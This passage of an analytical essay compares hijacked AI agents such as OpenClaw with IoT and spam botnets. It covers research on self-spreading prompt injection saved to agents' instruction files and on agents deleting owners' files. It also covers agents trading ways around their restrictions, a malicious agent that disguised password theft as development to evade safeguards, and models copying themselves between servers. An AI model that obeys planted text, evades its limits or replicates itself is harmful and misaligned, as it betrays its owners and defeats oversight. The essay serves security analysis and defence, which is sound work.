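Attackers may also steal keys from a company that holds them for many customers, as they did in 2025 with the tokens of Salesloft's Drift chatbot. One such break-in can give them as much access as thousands of separate infections.

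### Text that spreads between agents

Mirai grew because each infected device searched for other devices to infect. For a hijack to spread between agents in the same way, each agent that read the planted text would have to keep it, act on it and pass it to other agents. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested whether agents would do this, both in closed environments.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on unmodified OpenClaw on an isolated network. The attack aimed to make the agent save the attacker's text in its own instruction files, so that the text would take effect again in every new session. It succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, which covered every combination of three ways of delivering the text, three harmful tasks and five language models, with an average of 50 trials per combination.

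The delivery method made a large difference. When an infected agent recommended a malicious skill to another agent, the attack succeeded 82% of the time, and none of the five models reliably resisted it. Agents pass on a skill as an exact copy, but when they had to repeat the text in a message, they introduced small changes. The researchers found that these changes were the main reason chains of infection died out. The longest chains were five agent-to-agent steps.

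Zhang and colleagues also tested defences. OpenClaw's existing sandbox setting, which confines the agent so that it cannot change files elsewhere on the computer, stopped the attack completely. But none of the configurations they examined, which owners had made public, had the controls that would have broken the cycle switched on. Adapted versions of the attack worked about as well on Hermes Agent, a separate product with its own code, so the problem is not limited to OpenClaw.

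*Mind Viruses* (2026), by Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, tested whether text could spread through persuasion alone. In one experiment, six agents shared a programming project, and the researchers gave one of them a belief to promote. Harmless beliefs, such as a love of whales, spread more easily than harmful ones, such as the idea that AI should dominate people. That idea caught on among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

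The second experiment resembled a large network of strangers. Agents exchanged messages in pairs and afterwards kept only what they had saved in files. The texts now included instructions for actions, ranging from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting the owner's files. All four texts spread among agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. According to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026), Haiku agents in one run emptied a home directory containing login keys and a programming project after the text described this as tidying a shared computer.

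Agents were more likely to spread the text if they had saved it in their soul file, which OpenClaw loads at the start of each session. These agents infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was only 17% for agents that had saved the text in another file, mostly because they never mentioned it again.

Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule for when such text would spread out of control. If each meeting passes it on with probability *p*, the number of infected agents grows exponentially once each of them meets more than 1/*p* others. That takes two meetings at 55% and six at 17%. By this rule, the texts were contagious enough to spread through a whole network. But the rule assumes that every meeting is like those in the experiment, where two agents talked privately and had little else to do. Agents with another task often forgot to pass the text on.

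When the researchers moved to a more realistic setting, an imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents, messages that depended on persuasion failed to spread. Other posts drowned them out, agents were more suspicious of what they read there, and the agents that did repost the messages diluted them. Only a version that relied partly on a conventional malicious script had moderate success, on one model. The team also searched archived posts from the real Moltbook and found several attempts to spread similar messages, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

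In the most encouraging result, Papadopoulos and colleagues added a one-paragraph warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' instructions, and infections fell to almost nothing. Some of the warned agents persuaded infected ones to remove the text. The researchers then spent 15 rounds trying to develop a text that could beat the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5. The Hacker News reports that none of more than 150 candidates spread beyond one agent.

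A developer could easily include a one-paragraph warning with every copy of an assistant, but I would be wary of relying on it alone. The model has to weigh the warning against all the other text it reads, while a sandbox works even when the model has been fooled. The warning also addresses text that tries to copy itself, so it would be much less help against a skill that steals keys and never mentions other agents.

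### Claims of OpenClaw botnets

Several publications have reported that OpenClaw botnets already exist, some of them with very large numbers. The best-known figures do not hold up well.

Digital Watch's *OpenClaw exploits spark a major security alert* reported more than 30,000 "compromised" installations and cited an advisory from the security company Flare. That advisory appears to be Cheek's article, which says that Flare knew of over 30,000 "exposed" instances. Cheek reports malicious activity among them, including stolen keys and intercepted messages, but not how many were affected. The 30,000 figure also matches Cruz's count of OpenClaw copies that anyone could contact. A count of agents that were open to attack was therefore misreported as a count of agents that had been attacked.

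The *OpenClaw Insight Digest* states that hijacked OpenClaw agents "now number over 300,000 globally", but no primary source for this has turned up. The figure may derive from the 312,000 results Cheek's article reports from a search for machines that accept connections on port 18789, OpenClaw's default. A port is a numbered channel for network traffic, and any program can use that number, so the results could include machines that weren't running OpenClaw. Cruz checked whether OpenClaw was answering on the same port and found about a tenth as many copies, though this was ten days earlier.

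The larger figure is also implausible when compared with OpenClaw's own usage data. Zhang and colleagues cite this data, which showed more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. It can miss copies whose owners have switched reporting off, but 300,000 hijacked agents would be over seven times the number recorded.

TweakTown's *OpenClaw trojan uses AI agents to take control of 28,000 systems* makes a different mistake by describing OpenClaw itself as malware. The 28,000 figure may come from SecurityScorecard, which had found exposed copies of OpenClaw at 28,663 addresses.

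DataDome, a company that blocks unwanted automated traffic, has better evidence because it observed the servers' traffic directly. *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* describes how DataDome's researchers located servers running OpenClaw and looked for traffic from them on its customers' websites. The researchers found the servers copying prices and product listings from travel and retail sites. They also found attempts to break into accounts and signs of payment fraud, and about half of all requests were searches for security flaws.

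That is good evidence that people used servers with OpenClaw on them for abuse, but much weaker evidence that they had hijacked those servers. DataDome gives no count and does not mention an owner who lost control, malware on a machine or a command-and-control server. Most of the machines were at cheap cloud companies, chiefly DigitalOcean. DataDome points out that cheap hosting suits anyone who wants disposable machines, so a scraping business could have rented the servers and installed OpenClaw itself. But many ordinary owners used the same kind of hosting, as Cruz found, and left their assistants exposed. The traffic fits both explanations, and the simpler one is that the operators were paying for their own servers.

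Botnet researchers have been more cautious. *OpenClaw or Open Botnet?* (guofei, 2026), written for a security laboratory at Texas A&M University in May, said that criminals "could" turn OpenClaw agents into botnets. A report in October described a malicious agent that recruited others to mine cryptocurrency. That report and the token scheme that Unit 42 found suggest that small fleets of hijacked agents are a realistic prospect and may already exist. Nobody has yet published a measurement of such a fleet comparable to the hourly counts of Mirai's bots.

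### Recruiting agents and recruiting devices

Mirai got into devices with working passwords, and Kimwolf got into devices that accepted commands without a password. An attacker may be able to hijack an agent with only a paragraph of persuasive text. This takes little programming knowledge, and there is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct. So far, though, criminals have made little use of this method. In the skills that researchers collected, text mostly served to get conventional malware onto a computer. That may be because infostealers already make money, while subtler attacks on agents are not yet known to be profitable.

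Text is also less dependable than a factory password, which works on every camera that still has it. The same text may succeed in only four runs out of ten on the same model. A model that resists one kind of attack may also be vulnerable to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune in the chain experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues, where it deleted the self-copying text from its soul file and warned the other agent. In the tests by Spira and colleagues, OpenClaw running the same model obeyed the planted instructions ten times out of ten. The model had apparently learned to distrust text with instructions to copy it, but not text that came with something its user had requested.

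A botnet operator can tolerate that unreliability because many agents share a model, but the shared model also helps defenders. When a provider makes its model more resistant to prompt injection, it protects every agent that uses the model, including those whose owners have never heard of the attack. Nobody could protect all of Mirai's cameras this way. A marketplace can also quickly delete a malicious skill, which protects all future users.

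Such fixes protect some agents much better than others. Deleting a skill from ClawHub does not undo what it has already installed, and Unit 42 describes early skills that set up a scheduled task so that the attacker's connection would survive the skill's removal. A better model does not close an exposed control panel. OpenClaw's owners also have to install updates themselves. Cheek reports that one serious flaw affected every version before 2026.1.29, so anyone who installed OpenClaw early and never updated it still has the flaw.

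## What accounts and voices are worth to an attacker

A hijacked camera gives an attacker an internet connection, a home internet address and a little computing power. These are worth very little, so botnet operators have made money by collecting devices in enormous numbers. A hijacked agent lets an attacker use someone's accounts and exploit the trust that other people place in messages from those accounts. A thousand agents may be worth more than a million cameras for fraud, but they would be nearly useless for flooding a website.

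### Bandwidth and home addresses

Denial-of-service attacks make the most direct use of a botnet's size. *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare linked the two botnets to a record attack of 31.4 terabits per second, more than four times the record of May 2025. If two million devices had taken part equally, each would have sent about 16 megabits per second, which many home connections can support.

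Demand for such attacks was high. The U.S. Department of Justice counted more than 200,000 attack commands from Aisuru's operators and customers, 90,000 from JackSkid's and 25,000 from Kimwolf's. Attackers can aim several commands at one target, so there were probably fewer victims than commands.

Operators can also rent out the devices' home internet addresses as residential proxies. Websites often block or slow down visitors from data centres, where much automated traffic comes from, but they are reluctant to block a household that might be a customer. Businesses that copy prices from other companies' sites will pay for such addresses, and so will criminals who want to log in to a stolen account without setting off a location check.

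When mail providers began to block IP addresses known for spam, spammers started sending through hijacked home computers, which encouraged the growth of large botnets, according to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008). Of the 40,864 bots in the study that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a single widely used blocklist. Among bots listed only after they received orders to send spam, half were listed within an hour and a half. An address can therefore lose much of its value for spam on its first day, so the operator has to keep finding new ones.

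### The economics of spam

*Spamalytics* is unusual in measuring what a botnet's messages earned. The researchers studied Storm, a peer-to-peer botnet in which some bots relayed orders from the operators' servers to the bots that sent the mail. In spring 2008 they ran eight of these relays themselves and changed the links in some of the messages. Anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site, where the researchers could count visits and attempted purchases without taking anyone's money.

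One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The other two invited people to download a supposed electronic postcard. In the original version, this download was the malware that turned a computer into a Storm bot.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool postcard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to bots | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
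| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The 28 purchases would have totaled $2,731.88, or less than four cents for each of the 75,869 bots that connected to the researchers' machines, although many of those bots also sent other spam.

Kanich and colleagues saw only about 1.5% of Storm, so the botnet as a whole could still have been profitable. Scaling up from that share, they estimated that the pharmacy campaign brought in about $7,000 a day on average, or $9,500 on days when it was active. If Storm had sent the spam without a break, the campaign would have brought in about $3.5 million a year, and they thought about half of that would have gone to the pharmacy's owners. These estimates rest on only 28 purchases, and the researchers warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

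Hiring someone to send the pharmacy spam at the going rate of just under $80 per million messages would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times the value of the observed purchases. The researchers therefore suspected that Storm's operators were running the campaign for themselves.

Storm was much better at recruiting computers than at selling. Its postcard messages were roughly 50 to 70 times as likely to get someone to run a program as its pharmacy messages were to produce a purchase. But spam filters stopped most of the mail. In Gmail test accounts, only about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox. Storm's bots also collected email addresses from the computers they infected. The operators later sent spam to those addresses, but the messages did not appear to come from anyone the recipients knew.

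### What an agent adds

An attacker who controls an agent can write to the user's contacts under a name they know. The agent may also have permission to spend money, change files or accept meetings. A mailbox is valuable partly because many other services send their password-reset links there.

Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026) found that, of 1,937 skills examined on ClawHub, 336 requested access to Google Workspace and 170 to Microsoft 365, in some cases including permission to change mail, read every file and write to the calendar. More than 127 requested passwords or private keys, such as the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet or the master password of a password manager. Cyera, which sells data security, did not measure how many owners had agreed to these requests.

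Private data makes a fraud more convincing. Someone who can read a builder's mail knows which customer is waiting for an invoice and roughly how much they expect to pay. Storm's operators knew nothing about the people they wrote to, so they sent everyone much the same advertisement.

An attacker who hijacks an account also gains its reputation. *COMPA* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2013) explains why criminals who once set up fake social media accounts turned to hijacking real ones. A real account has a history and a network of people who trust it. It is also harder to clean up, because the social network has to give it back to its owner instead of deleting it as it would a fake one.

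Agents vary much more in value to an attacker than cameras do. Cyera found OpenClaw servers exposed to the internet, including one linked to an American government organisation and others belonging to at least two companies worth more than $20 billion each. Most were at cloud companies and could not be traced to a particular business. An attacker would have to search many mailboxes to find a valuable one. A person used to have to do that work, but the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners have reported that attackers now use AI models to sort stolen data.

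### A thousand agents and a million cameras

A million cameras sending 16 megabits per second each could produce 16 terabits per second, about half the record attack. A thousand agents on similar home connections could produce 16 gigabits per second, a thousandth as much. An agent on a company's servers may add nothing, since hijacking it does not normally give the attacker control of the company's network connection.

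Fraud, unlike spam, can succeed with just one account. In business email compromise, a criminal uses a hijacked or imitated email account to persuade someone to send money, often by changing the bank details on a real invoice. The FBI received about 21,000 complaints of this kind in 2024, with reported losses of about $2.8 billion, or around $130,000 per complaint. By comparison, the 350 million pharmacy messages in *Spamalytics* led to less than $3,000 in attempted purchases.

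The comparison overstates how well the fraudsters did, because people seldom file complaints about attempts that failed. Some of the criminals also used lookalike addresses, so not all of the losses came from hijacked accounts. Even so, a fraudster could fail with nearly all of a thousand accounts and still earn more than Storm did from its pharmacy spam.

| Use | A million cameras | A thousand agents with accounts |
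|---|---|---|
| Flooding a website | Up to about 16 terabits per second | About 16 gigabits per second, or less if companies host the agents |
| Renting out home addresses | A large supply | A small supply |
| Bulk spam | Very high volume, but blocklists catch many addresses within hours | Low volume, but from accounts with a good reputation |
| Payment fraud | Mainly useful for hiding where the attacker is | Access to invoices, contacts and sometimes payments |
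| Theft of private data | Mostly video | Mail, files and saved passwords |

### Earlier abuse of trusted accounts

Criminals exploited trust between friends long before AI agents existed. Koobface, a botnet that appeared on Facebook in July 2008, spread among users of social networks by infecting their computers (Villeneuve, 2010, *Koobface*). *Tracking Koobface* (Deibert and Rohozinski, 2011) gives an example of its bait, a link from a supposed friend to a video that claimed to show the recipient naked, filmed by a hidden webcam. People who followed the link got malware. According to Computerwoche's *Researchers take down Koobface servers*, one component then automatically tried to infect the victim's Facebook friends.

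*The Koobface Botnet and the Rise of Social Malware* followed one month of Koobface's activity on Facebook and Twitter. The botnet sent malicious links to more than 213,000 people, and the links received over 157,000 clicks. Storm's first postcard campaign sent 83.7 million messages and got 3,827 visits. The two studies counted different things, and one person can click several times, but counting methods alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference. Some of Koobface's "friends" were fake accounts that the bots had created to befriend people, so even a recent, shallow connection seems to have helped.

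Koobface's operators made more than $2 million between June 2009 and June 2010, and a server texted the daily total to four Russian phone numbers. That is less than the estimated yearly revenue from Storm's pharmacy spam. Koobface spread partly through friendships, but its money came from many tiny payments, and Deibert and Rohozinski found it difficult to say who, if anyone, had lost it. The operators made little use of what the accounts contained. An attacker with an agent's access to mail and payments would have more profitable options.

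*COMPA* gives an idea of how common hijacked accounts were by 2011. Egele and colleagues analysed three months of public Twitter messages, about a tenth of everything posted, and looked for groups of accounts that suddenly began to post similar and uncharacteristic messages. They reported 383,613 hijacked accounts. This total is the sum of the results from two methods that overlapped considerably, so it probably counts some accounts twice. With the more productive method alone, they found about 331,000, after subtracting the cases they could not confirm. They also found 11,087 hijacked accounts in an older collection of Facebook posts.

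Many owners of the Twitter accounts had let the attacker in themselves. They had signed up for a service that promised more followers, given it their password and authorised its application to read and post for them. The application immediately advertised itself from each new account and supplied earlier victims as the promised followers. In 2017, a worm that imitated Google Docs also asked people for permission to use their accounts. Installing an assistant or a skill now involves similar requests, which a useful product has good reason to make.

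Three months later, 76% of the suspicious tweets were gone, but 96% of the accounts that had sent them remained. Twitter or the owners had apparently removed the tweets and kept the accounts. This is clearly the best outcome for owners, but an attacker who still has access can use the account again.

An attacker can do a lot of damage with a single well-known account. On July 4, 2011, attackers used the Twitter account of Fox News's politics desk to falsely announce that President Obama had been assassinated. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele et al., 2015) attributes losses of several billion dollars on financial markets to false news from hijacked media and business accounts.

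Trend Micro described malware called SORVEPOTEL that spread through WhatsApp in 2025, mainly in Brazil. It arrived as a compressed file from one of the recipient's contacts. If the recipient opened the file on a computer that was logged in to WhatsApp, the malware sent it to all of that person's contacts and groups. WhatsApp often suspended the accounts because they sent so many messages. The malware did not need the WhatsApp password, because the owner had already logged in. An attacker could misuse an agent with an open connection to a messaging account in the same way.

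In September 2026, researchers showed that such a worm could spread without anyone opening a file. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) describes a demonstration on WeChat, a Chinese app for messages, calls and many other services. One phone called a second and took over its WeChat account while it was ringing, and the second phone then did the same to a third. The attacker could then read and send messages and make calls as the owner.

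The attack worked only if the caller was on the victim's friend list, but Calif points out that an attacker could first take over a friend's account. The restriction would then help the worm, because each new victim's friend list would identify people whose phones accept calls from that account, whereas Mirai's bots had to search the internet at random for targets.

WeWorm was only demonstrated on three phones, so Calif's warning that it could have reached more than a billion is an extrapolation. Calif reported the flaw to Tencent, WeChat's owner, on July 24, and by August 28 Tencent had used its own servers to block the attack for every user. Tencent told reporters it had no reason to believe any users were affected, according to The Next Web's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm that spreads through phone calls*. The speed of the work is more worrying, because Calif's team, working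 with AI, found the flaw and wrote a first working attack in about two days, then built the worm in another week.

### Imitating the owner

Koobface sent the same few lures to everybody, and a careful reader might have noticed that a friend was writing oddly. An attacker who hijacks an agent that drafts its owner's mail gets examples of how the owner writes to a boss, a sister or a customer. Egele and colleagues recognised that attackers could evade their detection system by imitating each victim's habits, but expected this to take a lot of time and computing power. With a language model and a full mailbox, it would take much less of both.

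Software can now also clone a person's voice from a short recording, and people's accounts often contain such recordings, for instance in voice messages. In a study published in 2025, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley played listeners a real voice and its clone. Listeners thought both clips came from the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

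In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which all the other participants were fakes that looked and sounded like senior colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of the first message, but the call removed the doubt. A call is a much better check on a strange request if the person who received the request makes the call, to a number they already have.

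None of the hijacked agents described earlier used a cloned voice, so the risk that one will is inferred by analogy. An attacker who controls a real account may not need to clone a voice, because people are less likely to ask for proof of identity when a message appears below last week's conversation with a friend than when it comes from an unknown number.

### Experiments on persuasion

An attacker with many accounts would still need to persuade the people those accounts contact. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could persuade people better than skilled humans could. In 18,978 text conversations, a model or a human tried to change a participant's opinion on a British policy question or, in the last experiment, to get a donation. Participants were not told which they were talking to.

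Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions moved opinions by 8.3 percentage points compared with a neutral chat, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In the donation experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus to keep or give to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and a model raised it by 21.3 pence.

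The models seem to have won mainly by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The models did no better than debaters with extra coaching when the researchers held them to human length and speed. A model impersonating an account's owner would probably lose much of its advantage, because it would have to write like the owner, and a friend who suddenly sent 300 words of statistics about a charity would seem strange. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

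Participants' sense of whether their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong. The models' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. That limits how much a single conversation can change someone's politics, but it matters less for fraud, where the victim only has to believe the story until the payment goes through.

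*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) covers a case closer to a hijacked assistant working on its own user. Velez and colleagues gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points in another group after a single openly persuasive conversation. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through an argument.

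The weak result is reassuring about a hijacked assistant that tries to change its owner's politics, but it may be less so about shopping or investment, where owners ask for a recommendation and want to follow it. The financial-adviser skill that Unit 42 found on ClawHub exploited that willingness. A hijacked agent can also start a conversation with its owner's contacts, which the chatbot in the experiment could not do.

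Neither study tested messages from a friend's real account. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders and participants were strangers, and that messages between people who already know each other can be unusually effective. The best evidence for this comes from voting. *Friend-to-Friend Texting Increases Voter Turnout* (Schein, 2020) covers a study of an app that helped people text their friends before the 2018 American midterm elections. The texts raised the friends' turnout by about 8 percentage points. Northeastern Global News (2026) reports that text messages in another study of the same elections raised turnout by only 0.25 points.

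The estimate for friends is very uncertain. *A Digital Field Experiment Reveals Large Effects of Friend-to-Friend Texting on Voter Turnout* gives a range of 1.2 to 15.3 points, though even the bottom of that range is nearly five times the effect in the other study. The two studies also used different designs and reached different people. A reminder to vote is harmless, and the friend really did send it. A request for money from a hijacked account might be much less effective, because people have learned to question such messages.

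Warnings can help if they are specific. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues on which AI had previously been persuasive. Showing people the chatbot's aim and exact instructions before the conversation reduced its influence on all 60, while a simpler label had little effect. Someone who receives a message from a friend's hijacked account gets no such warning and does not know there is anything to disclose.

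So far, there is little sign of this outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI persuaded people in the real world as well as it does in studies, the results should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use the same models. This is a fair objection to the more dramatic predictions about elections, but it is weaker for fraud, because a victim may never learn whether a person or a model wrote the message.

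### Limits on the attacker

Email and messaging providers limit how much one account can send. A personal Gmail account can send about 500 emails a day, so a thousand of them could send at most about half a million. By comparison, the small part of the Storm botnet that Kanich and colleagues observed was given more than 13 million pharmacy messages a day to send. Providers also notice sudden bursts of messages, and WhatsApp suspended the accounts of SORVEPOTEL's victims because of them. These limits protect well against bulk spam but do little to stop a single fraudulent message to an accountant.

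A model may refuse to take part, as some did in the experiments described earlier, and products such as ChatGPT Agent restrict what an agent can do unsupervised. These safeguards work only if the attacker goes through the agent. An attacker who has copied the agent's access tokens can use the accounts directly and write the messages by hand or with another model.

Each message an attacker sends from a hijacked account may make the owner's contacts suspicious. A sister may well wonder why her brother needs gift cards, and she can phone him, whereas nobody knows a hijacked camera well enough to see that it is behaving strangely. One suspicious reply may end the attacker's use of the account. The risk is greatest when the attacker writes to everyone at once, and much smaller when the message is one the recipient was expecting, such as an invoice.

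## How operators keep control, and who runs the model

An operator cannot use an infected device after losing contact with it. The bots need a way to get their orders, and defenders who discover it can often block it. Operators have used three main designs for command and control, and they moved to more complicated ones largely because defenders kept breaking the simple ones.

### From one server to none

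In many early botnets, every bot joined an online chat room and the operator typed orders into it. Later operators used web servers that the bots checked at intervals. A central server is easy to set up, and an order can reach the whole botnet within seconds. But each bot has to carry the server's address, so a researcher who captures one copy of the malware can usually find the address. The hosting company can then disconnect the server. If the bots look up a domain name instead, the operator can move to another host, but the company that registered the name can cancel it.

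Computed domain names let bots find their operator without a fixed address. Each bot used a formula to turn the day's date into a list of domain names, most of them unregistered. The operator used the same formula, registered one of the names and waited for the bots to try it. If defenders shut that domain down, the bots would try a new list the next day.

Every bot contained the formula, so defenders could extract it, work out future domain names and register them first. In early 2009, researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, did this to Torpig, a botnet that stole bank details, and controlled it for ten days. They saw about 180,000 infected computers in that time.

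This defence can be expensive, because defenders have to register every domain name the bots might try, while the operator needs only one. In November 2008 the Srizbi spam botnet lost its usual servers, and the security company FireEye began registering the names its bots would try next. FireEye soon stopped because of the cost, and the operators registered later names and regained control of their bots. The Conficker worm made this defence much harder by increasing the number of names it generated from 250 a day to 50,000.

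In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots and passes orders to them, so defenders have no central server to seize. But orders travel more slowly than from a central server, and the software is harder to write. GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole from bank accounts, used this design and kept computed domain names as a backup way to reach its bots.

Peer-to-peer bots have to accept new members, and they cannot easily tell a defender's computer from another bot. *Spamalytics* ran eight of Storm's relays this way. Defenders can also add so many of their own machines that the bots' peer lists contain little else, and those machines then work as a sinkhole.

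The designs overlapped in time. Storm was already peer-to-peer in 2007, before Conficker existed, and Mirai's operators went back to central servers in 2016. But defenders still force operators to change their designs. XLab reported that unknown people took down Kimwolf's control domains at least three times in December 2025. Its operators then had the bots look up the server's address through an Ethereum blockchain record, which no domain company can cancel.

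### What control of a hijacked agent rests on

An attacker who has copied an agent's access tokens may never need to contact the agent again. The attacker can use the accounts from another computer while the agent keeps working normally for its owner. Control lasts until the tokens expire or someone revokes them. There is no control server to find, because the attacker connects directly to the mail or storage company, as the owner's software does.

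An attacker can also keep control through instructions left in a skill or in files that the agent rereads, as in the *AgentWorm* tests. These instructions keep the agent hijacked, but the attacker cannot change them without some way to reach the agent again. The financial-adviser skill on ClawHub provided a way by repeatedly fetching a product list that its publisher could edit. This setup resembles a central command server and has the same weakness, because blocking one website would cut off new orders.

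A third possible control channel is text that the agent will read again, such as a shared document or a web page it checks every morning. Anyone who can edit the text may be able to give the agent new instructions, and defenders could hardly block a whole document service or mail company. But the attacker's control would be unreliable, because the agent might ignore the text on any given day.

Agents have already used an ordinary website to coordinate, though nobody had hijacked them and no operator was directing them. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, describes how agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts on a largely dormant German programmers' wiki. They were supposed to have little more than read access to the internet, but the wiki accepted changes through the kind of web request they could make. Using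 more than 3,700 invented identities, they traded answers and ways around their restrictions. The episode suggests that a large group of agents can exchange messages without a server built for the purpose.

In all three arrangements, there may be no implanted program to find. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that small text files totalling about 50 kilobytes define an agent like OpenClaw. Security software can recognise known malware, but a line in a memory file telling the agent to copy a certain person in on invoices looks the same whether the owner or an attacker wrote it. Stolen tokens may leave no trace on the owner's computer apart from whatever malware took them.

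### The leash

A hijacked camera costs its operator almost nothing to run, because the household pays for the electricity and the internet connection. An agent needs a language model to act, and somebody has to provide the computing power for every step it takes.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute considers this a serious limit on attackers. They can escape a provider's monitoring by using an open-weight model, but then they have to pay for the computing. "Either way it's a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," he told Sabin.

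In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to target about thirty organisations. AI agents were doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic could see the activity because the requests passed through its service, whereas a camera's manufacturer normally cannot see what the camera is doing.

That view is less useful when the attacker has hijacked somebody's assistant. The provider sees a paying customer's agent reading and sending mail, which is what the customer bought it for. An attack on thirty organisations involves many suspicious requests, but a fraudulent invoice may take only one email. The provider can still stop the agent if it notices that something is wrong.

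The owner, who pays for the model, may not notice the attacker's use either, because a flat monthly subscription costs the same however much the agent is used. An owner who pays for each request might see a sudden increase in the bill.

Even an attacker who has to pay for computing may not need to pay much. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, a model could read 1,000 emails from a stolen mailbox, each about 500 tokens long, for 50 cents. The average reported loss from business email compromise was about $130,000. Computing costs may therefore limit a swarm that has to work continuously on millions of machines, but they do little to discourage fraud with a few well-chosen accounts.

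Open-weight models have no provider that can cut off a copy running elsewhere. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that in a number of cases attackers had switched to such models after running into Claude's safeguards, according to Sabin. These models are also improving. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Stronger safeguards would give only limited protection in an open-weight model, because people who have the model's files can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

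The strength of the leash depends on where the model runs:

| Where the model runs | Who pays | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| On a provider's servers, through the hijacked owner's account | The owner | The provider or the owner, if either notices |
| On a provider's servers, through the attacker's own account | The attacker | The provider |
| On a provider's servers, through a stolen key | The key's owner | The provider or the key's owner |
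| On a stranger's computer, left open to the internet | The computer's owner | The computer's owner |
| On rented computers, using an open-weight model | The attacker | The hosting company |
| On hijacked devices, using an open-weight model | The devices' owners | No single company |

### An agent built to use other people's models

Some attackers now look for models that strangers are paying for, a practice called LLMjacking. In summer 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured the full instructions of a malicious agent designed to work this way. The agent's operators had tried to use the researchers' honeypot, which imitated an unprotected AI service, as a free model.

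*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agent was built to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without human approval. Its instructions included about 74 tools for tasks such as scanning the internet, stealing passwords and databases, and managing botnets. They also presented password theft as legitimate software development to get around commercial models' safety controls. Using a stranger's model saved the operators money, hid their identities, and meant that a provider's ban would fall on someone else's account.

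This is good evidence that criminals are trying to escape Lee's leash, but weaker evidence that they have succeeded, because the honeypot did not run the agent's tools. The 100,000 actions are a design limit, and Poireault gives no number of victims. The honeypot received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but those figures cover everyone who contacted it. Symantec found nothing new in the individual techniques and was more concerned that someone with little skill could give the agent a goal and leave it to work.

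The October press report about an agent that recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency appears to describe the same case. In Poireault's account, however, the agent used other people's models to plan its attacks, then used its own tools to attack separate victims and install the mining software on their machines. Nothing in that account suggests that it took over anyone's personal assistant, so the case should not count as an example of a botnet of hijacked agents.

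Attackers who steal access to a model can still lose it, because the provider can cancel a stolen key and the owner of an exposed model can close it. The attackers then have to find another key or model, much as Storm's operators had to keep replacing computers that had landed on spam blocklists. Replacements are probably easier to find if many people leave their models open, as people running OpenClaw did with their control panels.

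### Running a model on hijacked devices

An attacker could also avoid both the provider and the bill by running an open-weight model on the victims' own machines. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and other institutions, built a research worm that ran its model on computers it had already taken over. The model worked out a separate attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm uses a fixed set of flaws and can't spread once they are fixed.

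Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, had an open-weight model copy itself from the United States to Canada, Finland and India. The model had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that each successful hop averaged about 50 minutes. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* includes the objection that such models are easy to notice when moved and expensive to run. A household device seems a particularly poor place to hide one.

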